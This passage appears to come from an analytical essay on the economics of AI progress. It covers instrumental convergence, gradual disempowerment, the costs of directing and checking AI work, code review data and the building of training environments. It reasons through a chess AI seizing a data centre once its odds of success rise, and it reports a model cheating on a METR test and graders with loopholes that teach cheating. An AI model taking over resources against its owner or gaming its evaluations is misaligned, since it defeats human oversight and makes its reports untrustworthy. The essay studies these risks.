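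Omohundro also explained why capable systems might pursue goals consistently. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting fuel. Competitors can exploit anyone with such preferences, so markets push people and firms towards consistency. A system that could inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove these weaknesses before anyone exploited them. Customers also want agents that act consistently, so ordinary commercial pressure could help produce the kind of agent that later escapes that pressure.

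The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into two general claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A very intelligent system might care only about calculating the digits of pi, for example. The thesis is a claim about what is possible, not a prediction about which goals developers will actually produce.

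His second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. An agent is more likely to achieve its aim if it still exists later and still has the same aim. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources also help. Even a modest goal may have no stopping point. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it valued to do so.

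Gans is right that people choose the objective a system trains on, but the chess robot's owner chose chess and never asked for a robot that breaks into computers. Even so, theft or resistance is not worthwhile just because it could help a system reach its goal. Suppose a chess system can expect to win 1,000 more games if it cooperates with its owner. If it tries to seize a data centre, it will win 20,000 games if it succeeds and none if it fails. With a 3% chance of success, the attempt is worth an expected 600 games, so the system cooperates. At 6%, the attempt is worth 1,200, and the system stops cooperating even though its goal hasn't changed. Bostrom warned that a system may serve people because doing so helps its own aim, and stop as soon as circumstances change.

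He also listed conditions that weaken the argument. An agent may gain little by acquiring resources if it lacks the technology to do so efficiently, or if rivals of similar power have already taken them. Self-preservation is useful only to an agent whose goal extends into the future, so a system that cares about nothing beyond the current task has little reason to protect itself. In 1962, Good suggested that a selfish machine might be unwilling to design its replacement. Self-preservation could therefore slow the research loop he later made famous, unless the machine could make sure its successor shared its goal.

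In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test the second thesis, asking what an agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He finds that it would be somewhat biased towards choices that preserve its desires and keep its options open, but he considers this weak support for Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is the default. Developers don't pick desires at random, which could make catastrophe less or more likely. They aim for helpful systems, but they also train them to finish long tasks despite obstacles, and an owner trying to shut the system down is one such obstacle.

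If a system did act this way, people would lose the ability to choose the direction of AI progress, though not necessarily all at once. The system would still need computers owned by someone else, and would have to earn, borrow or steal the use of them.

### An economy that no longer needs people

The fifth argument is that small improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover or a system that turns on its owner. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, better known as "Gradual Disempowerment".

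People influence companies and governments partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly by doing work these institutions need. A company that mistreats its staff may lose them, and a government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its taxpayers healthy and educated. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, people lose the influence that comes from being needed. Their votes and purchases may then matter less too, because people without wages buy less and officials have less to fear from citizens they don't need. AI systems that write most of what people read could reinforce the change by persuading them that handing over more decisions is sensible.

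In this account there are still payers, prices and budgets, but Kulveit and colleagues deny that the money spent on AI would keep reflecting what people want.

Scott Alexander's blog post *Ascended Economy?* imagines a company whose batteries eventually help a mother buy a car to drive her child to soccer practice. The company replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a superintelligent program. Each replacement raises profits but removes a person who had purposes besides profit. If the company's customers and suppliers did the same, it could end up selling batteries to robots that mine the metal for more batteries.

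*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical future in which robots are legal persons. They become the main producers and consumers, and stock markets come to depend on industries in which robots serve other robots. Humans become a minority of both customers and voters.

It isn't obvious why such an economy would keep going. A firm that sells batteries to mining robots makes a profit for its owners, who presumably want to spend it on something. An economy with no human purpose would need firms that never pay their owners, or that own themselves. Competition might favour such firms. Suppose two companies of equal size both earn 20% a year on their capital. One reinvests everything, and the other pays half its profits to shareholders. After 20 years the first has about 38 times its original capital and the second less than 7, so the first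 holds 85% of their combined wealth. Its shareholders could end this by demanding a dividend, if they still had the power to make it pay.

Governments could also become less dependent on people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state that taxes AI with one that relies on oil revenue. Such a state gets little of its income from citizens' work, so it has less reason to look after them. The paper recommends that governments tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so.

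It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty. That is a poor description of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where the state has spent oil money on public jobs and services. But both are monarchies, which suggests that people can live fairly well on a state's resource income without having much say over what the state does. Norway was a working democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. When a country develops its political institutions may matter more than where its money comes from, which is a reason to be hopeful but also to act soon.

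Another weak point is that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes. The process these accounts describe could interrupt that progress. Workers who lose their wages stop being customers, and voters who feel ignored may elect someone who promises to shut the data centres down. The scenario therefore requires AI to finance itself before the backlash arrives. Edhan and Hellman's breakaway would supply the savings, but somebody would still have to buy the output.

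### Whether ownership keeps people in charge

The same objection applies to the argument that AI could have its own aims and to the argument that the economy could ignore people, which is that people own the AI. Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, raises it in response to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He accepts that people will no longer earn wages, but argues that a small fraction will still own capital that brings in a large income, and that superhuman AI can invest it for them. If each system does what its owner wants, the owner can also ask it whether a new arrangement would leave people powerless, and reject the arrangement if so.

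The same reply applies to Omohundro's robot. A chess robot that steals computing power is a defective product, and the company that sells it has a strong incentive to fix it. On this view, human incentives would prevent the escape, because nobody gains by building something that takes away their control.

But customers and developers can fix only the defects they notice. The chess system with a 3% chance of seizing the data centre behaves just like one that would never try, so it passes the same tests and wins the same customers. Selling more copies, or giving those copies access to more computers, might raise the chance to 6%.

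Owners also compete. One who insists on understanding every decision an AI system makes will be slower than a rival who lets it act without such checks, and may have to follow the rival or lose business. Both might prefer that everyone kept checking. A government could require this by law, but that would work only if rivals abroad did something similar.

Ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. If a court or a government takes shares from a person whose labour is worth nothing, she can't earn the money back as a worker could. Most people own little capital and would depend on taxes and transfers. *How to Count AIs* addresses the charge that A-corps would speed up disempowerment. It replies that the returns from automation have to go somewhere and that governments can redistribute them, and it leaves other kinds of disempowerment to politics. That is reasonable if governments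 still respond to citizens, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

Income can also stay in someone's name after they lose control of it. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the King doesn't decide how to spend the money. Future shareholders could similarly receive an allowance from companies they own only in name. But English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed, and his son James II lost the throne in 1688. People who own most of the world's wealth would probably also notice if they were losing it and fight back. Their chances would be worse against a government with automated police and soldiers, which would not depend on anyone's willingness to serve in the way Charles did.

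## What it costs people to direct AI and check its work

Owners who keep control of their AI systems still have to tell them what to do and check whether they did it. The costs of directing and checking are D and K in the payer's rule. Better chips and software make compute cheaper, but they don't lower the cost of an hour of a manager's attention.

Directing AI may take considerable effort, even though people can ask for something in a sentence and a good system can often guess the rest. One explanation from economics is that people often don't know what they want until they have thought about it.

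### Working out what an outcome is worth

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) split a decision into predicting the state of the world and judging what each action would be worth in that state. For example, a bank can use AI to predict whether a card payment is fraudulent. Unless the prediction is certain, the bank also has to judge how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer or to pay a thief.

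In their model, a person chooses between a safe action that always yields S and a risky one that yields either R, which is more than S, or r, which is less. The world has two possible states, and she doesn't know what the risky action yields in either, only that it yields R with probability v. The risky action yields less than S on average, so without more thought she chooses the safe one.

Suppose a hospital manager can keep the usual Saturday rota, which is worth 100, or open an extra operating theatre, which is worth 160 if it helps and 20 if it doesn't. The weekend is equally likely to be busy or quiet. On a busy weekend, the theatre could relieve the pressure or take staff away from emergencies. On a quiet one, it could shorten the waiting list or leave surgeons idle. She thinks the theatre is as likely to help as not on either kind of weekend, so it is worth 90 on average and she keeps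 the rota.

Now an AI system predicts with certainty that the weekend will be quiet. She still doesn't know whether the theatre is a good idea on a quiet weekend, so its average value remains 90 and the prediction has gained her nothing.

If she worked out the answer, she would open the theatre when it was worth 160 and keep the rota otherwise, for an average of 130. But thinking takes time. If she has a probability λ of reaching the answer in each period, and each period of delay multiplies the payoff by δ, then thinking it through is worth

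λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ) × (vR + (1 − v)S)

With a 50% chance of an answer each day and a 10% loss for each day of delay, this comes to about 118, so she should think. She breaks even at a daily chance of 25%, and below that she does better to ignore the forecast and keep the rota.

Without the forecast, her best strategy would be to work out what to do for one kind of weekend and gamble on the other, which is worth about 102. The forecast therefore raises the benefit of her thinking from about 2 to about 18, because she no longer wastes effort on a weekend that won't happen. Better AI can thus make human judgment more valuable, but in the model it has the opposite effect when judgment is quick enough, because someone who can easily think through every case in advance has less need of a forecast.

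The most questionable assumption is that only people can exercise judgment. Agrawal and colleagues thought AI could work out a person's payoffs only through rudimentary experiments. A language model trained on accounts of thousands of hospital weekends could now make a useful guess at them. Their basic model also assumes that the manager can't use her conclusion in later decisions, so she has to exercise judgment again each time.

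They accept that people can program their judgment into a machine once a situation has come up often enough. They speculate that machines would handle the most common situations, where people already know the best action, and the rarest ones, where a default rule is as good as any other choice. People would handle the situations in between. The cost of directing AI would then depend largely on how often whoever is paying wants something new.

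### Instructions that leave things out

Even someone who knows what she wants can't write all of it down. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the instructions people give to AI with the contracts they make with each other. A seemingly complete deal to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

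People leave such gaps because they fail to foresee something, because writing the clause would cost more than it was worth, or because no court could tell whether anyone had broken it. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose, intending to settle the matter when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI designers leave gaps for similar reasons, and that these gaps are routine and mostly unavoidable.

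Suppose the manager's time costs $150 an hour and an instruction takes her ten minutes to write, so it costs $25. It prevents a problem that arises in one rota in 500 and costs $1,000 to fix, so it saves an expected $2 per rota. It isn't worth writing for a single rota, but if she can reuse it for 20, it saves an expected $40. People who pay for AI work can therefore spread some of the cost of directing it over many tasks, much as developers spread the cost of engineering.

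Their main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room before somebody puts a vase in its path. If the robot's reward counts only boxes, it has no reason to avoid the vase. A worker paid by the box would walk around it even if her contract didn't mention vases, because law and custom fill the gaps in the contract. If she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job, or just feel ashamed.

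A general rule against breaking things wouldn't fill the gaps in the robot's instructions. If the robot's boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody would mind if it broke a vase, unless the patients believe the vase is sacred and that breaking it will anger the gods.

This problem has probably become less severe since 2018, because language models train on text full of laws and customs. A current model would probably avoid the vase, but the worker also expects a penalty if she breaks it. Knowing a custom may not be enough to make a model follow it. GPT-5.6 Sol had presumably read plenty about cheating before it extracted the hidden answer in METR's test. A payer can now leave more out of her instructions, but she then has to check how the system handled what she left out, which takes back some of the effort she saved.

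Automatic grading may leave people with more to check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on an economic result about jobs that are only partly measurable. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, a developer that trains a model on whatever a program can score risks making it neglect the rest of the task, which people would then have to check.

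### The gap between doing and checking

Catalini and colleagues expect judgment to become less scarce. They think agents that plan, experiment and simulate the consequences of their actions will take over much of the judgment that was left to people in earlier models. People's ability to check what an agent did would then limit growth.

In their model, computing power and recorded knowledge drive down the cost to automate. The cost to verify stays high partly because the world can take a long time to reveal a mistake. If m_A stands for the range of work agents can do and m_H for the range people can afford to check, the gap between them is

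Δm = m_A − m_H

When AI's output grows faster than people's capacity to check it, people can verify a smaller share of the work. Suppose a firm's staff have 100 hours a week for checking, and each task takes an hour to check. The staff can check everything if agents complete 100 tasks a week, but only 10% if agents complete 1,000.

Catalini and colleagues divide work into four zones according to the two costs. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

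| Zone | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Low | Affordable | A short reply to a customer |
| Runaway risk | Low | Unaffordable | A 300-page safety review of a chemical plant |
| Human artisan | High | Affordable | Repairing a leaking pipe in an old house |
| Pure tacit | High | Unaffordable | Bringing up a child |

The zones help explain why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code were the first successful products. Users could judge each result in seconds. As jobs get longer and riskier, they move into the runaway-risk zone, where a firm may still want to use AI without checking its output.

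A firm can make more money by leaving an AI agent's work unchecked. Suppose an agent uses $20 of compute on a task that is worth $200 if done correctly, and gets it right 90% of the time. If an employee checks the work, she catches every error, but her time costs $150 per task, so the firm makes an expected $10. If nobody checks, each error costs the firm $300, but its expected profit rises to $130, so it stops checking. If each error also costs other people $2,000, their expected loss is $200 per task, which is more than the firm gains. A law that made the firm pay for that loss would give it a reason to check again. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules for this purpose.

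They also worry that fewer people will be able to check AI's work, because junior staff learn by doing routine work and a firm that automates it trains fewer future experts. They cite a finding that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. Meanwhile, senior staff record what they know in data that can train their replacements.

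The argument's weak point is the inference that checking will be expensive because human time is scarce. People can check more work in the same number of hours if each check is faster. In the example with 1,000 tasks, the staff could still check everything if each check took six minutes. Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools could speed up checking by turning a long record of an agent's behavior into something an expert can read quickly. Their prediction holds only if these tools improve more slowly than the agents do.

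### Checks that a program can do

AI could also do the checking, but Catalini and colleagues consider this a tempting mistake. Suppose an AI system makes an error in 10% of its tasks, and an AI reviewer misses a fifth of those errors. Undetected errors remain in 2% of tasks. If a second reviewer also misses a fifth of the errors, independently of the first, the rate drops to 0.4%. If both reviewers miss the same errors, the rate stays at 2%, and the firm has paid for a second review that made it more confident without catching any more errors.

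This objection doesn't apply to proof assistants such as Lean, which are programs that accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from their rules. They aren't trained on data, so they don't share a language model's blind spots. A person still has to confirm that the theorem is the one she meant, but reading a theorem usually takes far less time than reading its proof.

Software tests offer weaker protection because, like a contract, they cover only the cases that somebody thought of. But they can replace a great deal of human checking. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an example. Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software, and Jarred Sumner wrote its first version in a language called Zig. It kept having memory errors, many of which the compiler for another language, Rust, would reject. Bun had grown to 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimated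 that a small team would need a full year to rewrite it.

He did it in 11 days with Anthropic's Claude. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns from one language to the other, and Claude wrote a guide based on the discussion. After a trial on three files, he set agents to work on all 1,448. Within about two minutes, they were interfering with each other's unsaved work. He changed the instructions for all of them and started again, eventually running 64 agents at once.

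The agents wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to assume it was wrong. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the translation at about two days, after which none of the code would compile. Fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took roughly another 12 hours. The agents then worked through Bun's test suite, which contains a million assertions about how the program should behave. The tests are in TypeScript, so they could run on both the old and new versions.

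Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and correcting their instructions, and he continued monitoring afterwards. He had estimated that the rewrite would take a small team a year, which is about 700 working days if the team has three people. Even if the total human time was several times 11 days, it was less than a tenth of that estimate.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the story, but some outside evidence supports it. The programmer Simon Willison inspected his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found signs that it was running the unreleased version of Bun (Willison, 2026). Sumner says the switch made the tool start 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

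The AI reviewers found real errors, including code that compiled but would have released the same memory twice. So copies of one model can catch each other's mistakes, at least when the reviewer doesn't see the reasoning behind the code. But the errors they caught don't show how many both copies missed. The compiler and the tests checked the code without relying on Claude's opinion.

Sumner also started with unusually good instructions. The old program specified almost everything the new one should do, and people had spent years building the tests. They had already done most of the work of directing the AI and checking its output, as METR does when it prepares a task. Someone who wanted an entirely new program would have neither an old version nor its tests.

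### Review when the code piles up

Ordinary programming at a company is a better test of whether checking limits AI, because the work is new. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it.

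He and colleagues studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Average output more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but in their main estimate, AI accounted for a 1.46-fold increase. Output rose only about 12% when developers first adopted AI, and most of the increase came as they used it more.

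The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because developers chose when to start. Two other statistical methods gave average gains from adoption of 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant. The company was also close to an ideal case, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was about 12% and could have been due to chance.

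The change in review is clearer. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human-written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

Given these shares and the growth in volume, the number of pull requests with a human-written comment rose by roughly two thirds, so reviewers didn't do less work. But the number with no human review rose about ninefold.

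Compute was a small part of the cost. Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request, which would pay for less than eight minutes of a colleague's time at $150 an hour. But spending had risen twentyfold since July 2025, so compute may not stay this cheap relative to people.

The company changed how much reading it required, rather than holding back the extra code until people had time to read it. Catalini and colleagues warned about this behavior, though it hasn't yet had the consequences they fear. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. These measures would reveal a sudden collapse in quality, but could fail to reveal security holes or code that nobody understands well enough to change later.

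Human review is also declining elsewhere, though for different reasons. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of merged changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

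For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% even in early 2024, before the paper's markers of AI use had appeared. Their low rate therefore partly reflects the kind of people who run fleets of agents, or the projects they work on.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged changes made by a person working with AI in open-source projects received no review or comment from anyone else. Developers with little ownership of the code received less scrutiny than core members. Changes that AI made alone got more attention, and only 1.3% of them were closed without a comment or review. Project members seem to watch an agent's work closely but trust a person who used one, even if that person didn't read the code carefully.

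AI-written changes may take longer to review than people's. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that the AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than people's, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. But it suggests that people may give one of the agents, OpenAI's Codex, simpler tasks. The comparison by He and colleagues is more informative about how much work checking takes, because it comes closer to holding the task constant.

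### From more code to more software

Developers can merge code without giving people software they want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with current developers would have been less reliable, because people with no visible AI use might be using it privately.

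The increase in developers' output got smaller at each step towards a finished product. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (numbered versions meant for users).

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which people and AI work at successive stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. That is low, so extra code is a poor replacement for the human work that follows it. With equal weights on the two inputs, a simple version of the model is

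Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is output, A is the code coming in and H is the human effort applied to it. Both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by about 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%, unless people put in more effort or AI takes over some of their part.

The result is strong evidence of a bottleneck, but it doesn't show that directing AI and checking its work make up the whole bottleneck. Developers also decide what to build and when to publish, and one release can contain more improvements than another. The study covers mainly public code, so it could miss gains in software that companies build for themselves.

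Customers may be a bottleneck too. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. If developers are adding apps that nobody wants, they need better judgment about what to make, and faster checking won't help.

### How to tell whether direction cost has vanished

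The minutes people spend specifying, correcting and checking each task are a better measure of the effort of directing AI and checking its work than the number of reviews. A company can halve its review rate because AI has become more reliable or because its staff have given up checking. The minutes need to be compared with the length of the task and the rate of errors that independent experts later find.

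Suppose a firm's employees spend 30 minutes directing and checking each agent task that would take a person eight hours. A year later, they spend the same 30 minutes on each task that would take 40 hours, and experts find errors no more often. Human time has fallen from about 6% of the task's length to just over 1%, so each employee can supervise five times as much work. That would loosen the constraint considerably, but the firm would still need another employee once its current staff had no time to supervise more tasks.

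An experiment could test whether the half-hour was still necessary. The firm would take a large sample of tasks that people wanted done, including new and messy ones. Agents would get the usual direction and checking for a randomly chosen half, and a one-sentence request with no follow-up for the rest. Months later, experts who didn't know which tasks had received the usual direction and checking would estimate what each result had been worth, counting any damage from errors.

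If supervised tasks were worth $2,000 on average and unsupervised ones $1,600, human involvement would be worth up to $400 a task. If the difference shrank to $20, it would make sense to pay a $150-an-hour employee for at most eight minutes per task, however long the agent worked on it.

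## How much human engineering each new AI skill needs

Directing an agent for eight minutes is only worthwhile if the agent can already do the job. The cost of giving it that ability is the engineering cost, E in the payer's rule, and people in the field disagree about how much engineering each new skill requires. Some expect general training to produce skills as a by-product, so that a developer improving its models overall also improves them at jobs nobody at the company has heard of. Others think people have to build most skills one at a time, and will do so only for jobs with enough customers.

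The disagreement matters most for rare jobs. Each is done too seldom to justify the cost of engineering AI specifically for it, but the cost of general training could be spread across millions of other tasks as well.

### How people build a training environment

A training environment for spreadsheets might be a copy of Excel in which the model can click on cells, type formulas and open files. Each task has a written request, such as one for a table of revenue by region, and a grader that compares the model's table with the right answer. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026, report that one copy of an application can support hundreds of tasks. In coding, an environment more often contains a single task, such as a program with a bug and some tests that fail until the model fixes the bug.

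Training compares many attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Developers therefore want tasks that are hard but possible, and some of the people interviewed wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts and a 92% chance in 128. Once the success rate reaches about 70%, the developer may replace the task with a harder one, so developers keep needing new tasks as models improve.

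The people interviewed worried most about cheating. A coding model may look up the published fix, or find it in later versions of the code that the engineers forgot to remove. One founder said it took many rounds of revision to close such loopholes. A loophole in the grader wastes computing and also trains the model to cheat more.

Specialist start-ups build many of the environments, as do the AI developers' own teams and data companies such as Mercor and Surge, which can staff a project quickly. Software companies sometimes seem to help simulate their own products. Much of this work isn't AI research. Someone writing a good accounting task needs to know accounting and to have spent a lot of time finding out where current models fail. Such experts are apparently easier to find than to manage, and one researcher worried about contractors who quietly let a language model do the work.

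Barber and Denain found that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and occasionally $20,000. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that a website replica costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds, which it can reuse for later models. A faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Sellers charge four or five times as much for an exclusive deal.

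The computing used to train on a task can cost more than the task itself. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize's founders, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), expected each attempt at a typical task to produce 500,000 tokens, or word fragments, within a year. At $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts would cost $480, and reusing the task in five training runs would cost $2,400. They concluded that skimping on the task would be foolish, since a poor one wastes the computing. Mechanize sells training environments, and its estimate relies on a list price and a forecast length. At the 100,000 tokens the founders reported for the time, five runs would cost $480. They also predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, more than most of the prices Barber and Denain heard a few months later.

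If a developer buys a $20,000 replica and 300 tasks at $1,000 each, then spends $2,400 per task on computing, the skill costs $1.04 million. If the developer earns 50 cents each time a customer uses the skill, it will recover the money after about two million uses, a number a spreadsheet skill could pass within days.

Environments started with mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. The market-size effect then led developers to build them for office work such as expense reports and customer records. One founder told Barber and Denain that the labs care about "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Mechanize launched with a bet that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary jobs, not from "geniuses in a data center".

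The total cost is large but not prohibitive. Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. They compare this with the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026.

### Whether skills spread

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel treats this spending as evidence that models generalise poorly, meaning they do badly on tasks unlike the ones they trained on. People don't practise every program they might ever use. He argues that teaching models Excel in advance is pointless if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AI that can replace human workers is not close if they won't.

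Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. The AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn this. Patel thinks the researcher overlooked that somebody would have to build a training process for the way this laboratory prepares its slides, then another for its next small task, whereas a human assistant would need only a few corrections.

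One reply to Patel is that it is cheaper to teach a skill once, during training, than separately for every customer. He accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is particular to one company. Another is that developers need these methods only until they have built an automated AI researcher, which will work out how to learn properly. He answers that such a researcher wouldn't need to make PowerPoint slides, so developers who teach models to make them must expect the models to keep generalising badly.

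That inference seems too strong. A developer that expected its models to learn on the job in three years would still want to sell them to consultants this year. The spending does show that general training alone hasn't yet produced good enough office skills.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the strongest answer to Patel when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He said Anthropic doesn't build reinforcement learning environments to cover every skill, just as it doesn't collect text to show a model every possible sentence. GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, trained on a narrow collection of mostly fiction and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had taught it, such as roughly continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei expects that as reinforcement learning tasks become more varied,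 models will likewise gain skills they weren't specifically trained on.

This would require a lot of tasks. Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* estimates that models would have to train on work that would take people around 10,000 years in total, about the effort that went into a product like Windows Server 2008. If a working year is 2,000 hours and each task would take a person eight hours, that is 2.5 million tasks. At $1,000 each, they would cost $2.5 billion, which the largest developers could afford. So if Amodei is right, people might pay once for a very broad set of skills, and the engineering cost of each rare skill would become tiny.

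Experiments so far partly support him. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) found that agents trained on copies of some websites also improved on sites they had never seen, and that adding more training sites helped. In *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026), one pass of training in a detailed simulated workplace raised a model's success rate on new tasks from about 25% to 37%, though it still failed at most of them.

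Skills learned from narrow practice seem to transfer less well to new tasks. In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) attribute agents' failures on many new tasks to the simple tasks in earlier training sets. One such agent failed when asked to find out which university runs a well-known archive of scientific papers, go to the university's website and look up how many undergraduates it has.

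Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was much better than earlier models at breaking into computer systems. It may have gained this skill without training environments built for it, though accounts differ. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic hadn't trained the model on security tasks and that the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge suspects that Anthropic did build environments for cyberattacks. He notes that the model improved enormously at attacks, a good deal at coding and less at most other things, as one would expect if it had trained in such environments. They would be easy to build, since there is plenty of free software to practise on and a program can check whether an attack succeeded.

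Millidge calls this speculation and has no inside information. The uneven gains also fit the other account, because finding a security hole requires much the same knowledge as fixing a bug. Even if The Batch is right, the skill that appeared is closely related to the one developers had spent the most on, so it doesn't follow that a model trained on coding will learn to recognise macrophages.

There may be an easier way to teach the skill. Amodei told Patel that models already learn well from material in their context window, the text and images they can consult while working. The biologist could show a model fifty labelled slides from her own laboratory and correct its first mistakes. She would have to spend the afternoon choosing slides, but nobody would have to build an environment. The work of teaching the skill would move from E to D, from the developer's engineers to the customer. For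 a rare task this could easily be the better option, provided the model learns reliably enough from the examples. Patel claimed in December that no model learned that reliably.

A fair test would be to give each new model a few hundred small tasks from occupations too small to interest a developer, along with whatever a new employee would get. If success rates rose as fast as they do in coding, models would be gaining skills that nobody had built into them.

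### Models that build the environments

Even if each skill needs its own environment, people may not have to build it. Chae and colleagues had language models copy real websites into working replicas, where an agent can practise without placing real orders. The training program can read the replica's internal data, so a grader can use that data, rather than another model's judgment, to check whether the agent did what the task required.

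Coding agents can also take over some specialist engineering. Simulating the environment often takes 50% to 90% of training time, and engineers have won awards for rewriting just one environment by hand to run faster. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026) describes a method for having coding agents do this. A small mistake in the simulation's rules can cause errors that build up over thousands of steps and teach the model something false, so the agents have to keep checking the new version against the old one until they match.

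There is usually no old version to check against. Barber and Denain quote a researcher who complained that people had made many useless environments by asking AI to copy a website and getting a buggy copy. Another common fault is a task that nobody could complete. *AutoGym* (2026) tries to prevent this by establishing that a valid solution exists before generating the task. Its introduction, written in September, still describes environments as expensive to build.

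Software can now generate environments in bulk, so Pandya, Gupta and colleagues (2026), at Microsoft Research, think the shortage has already shifted to environments that behave realistically, test something the agent gets wrong, and get harder as the agent improves. Their own system builds applications from written specifications and adjusts them as the model learns.

This should make the $20,000 replica much cheaper. It helps less with work that has no website to copy or database to check. People would also still decide which jobs to build environments for, unless developers let the models choose.

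### When agents are a better buy than engineers

Developers also need to improve the algorithms that train and run their models, and they can already choose whether to pay engineers or pay for AI agents to do this work. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. An agent is like a short robot that picks quickly and cheaply but can't reach the upper branches, while people pick more slowly but can reach every apple.

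If the tree starts full, the share of apples left after some picking is

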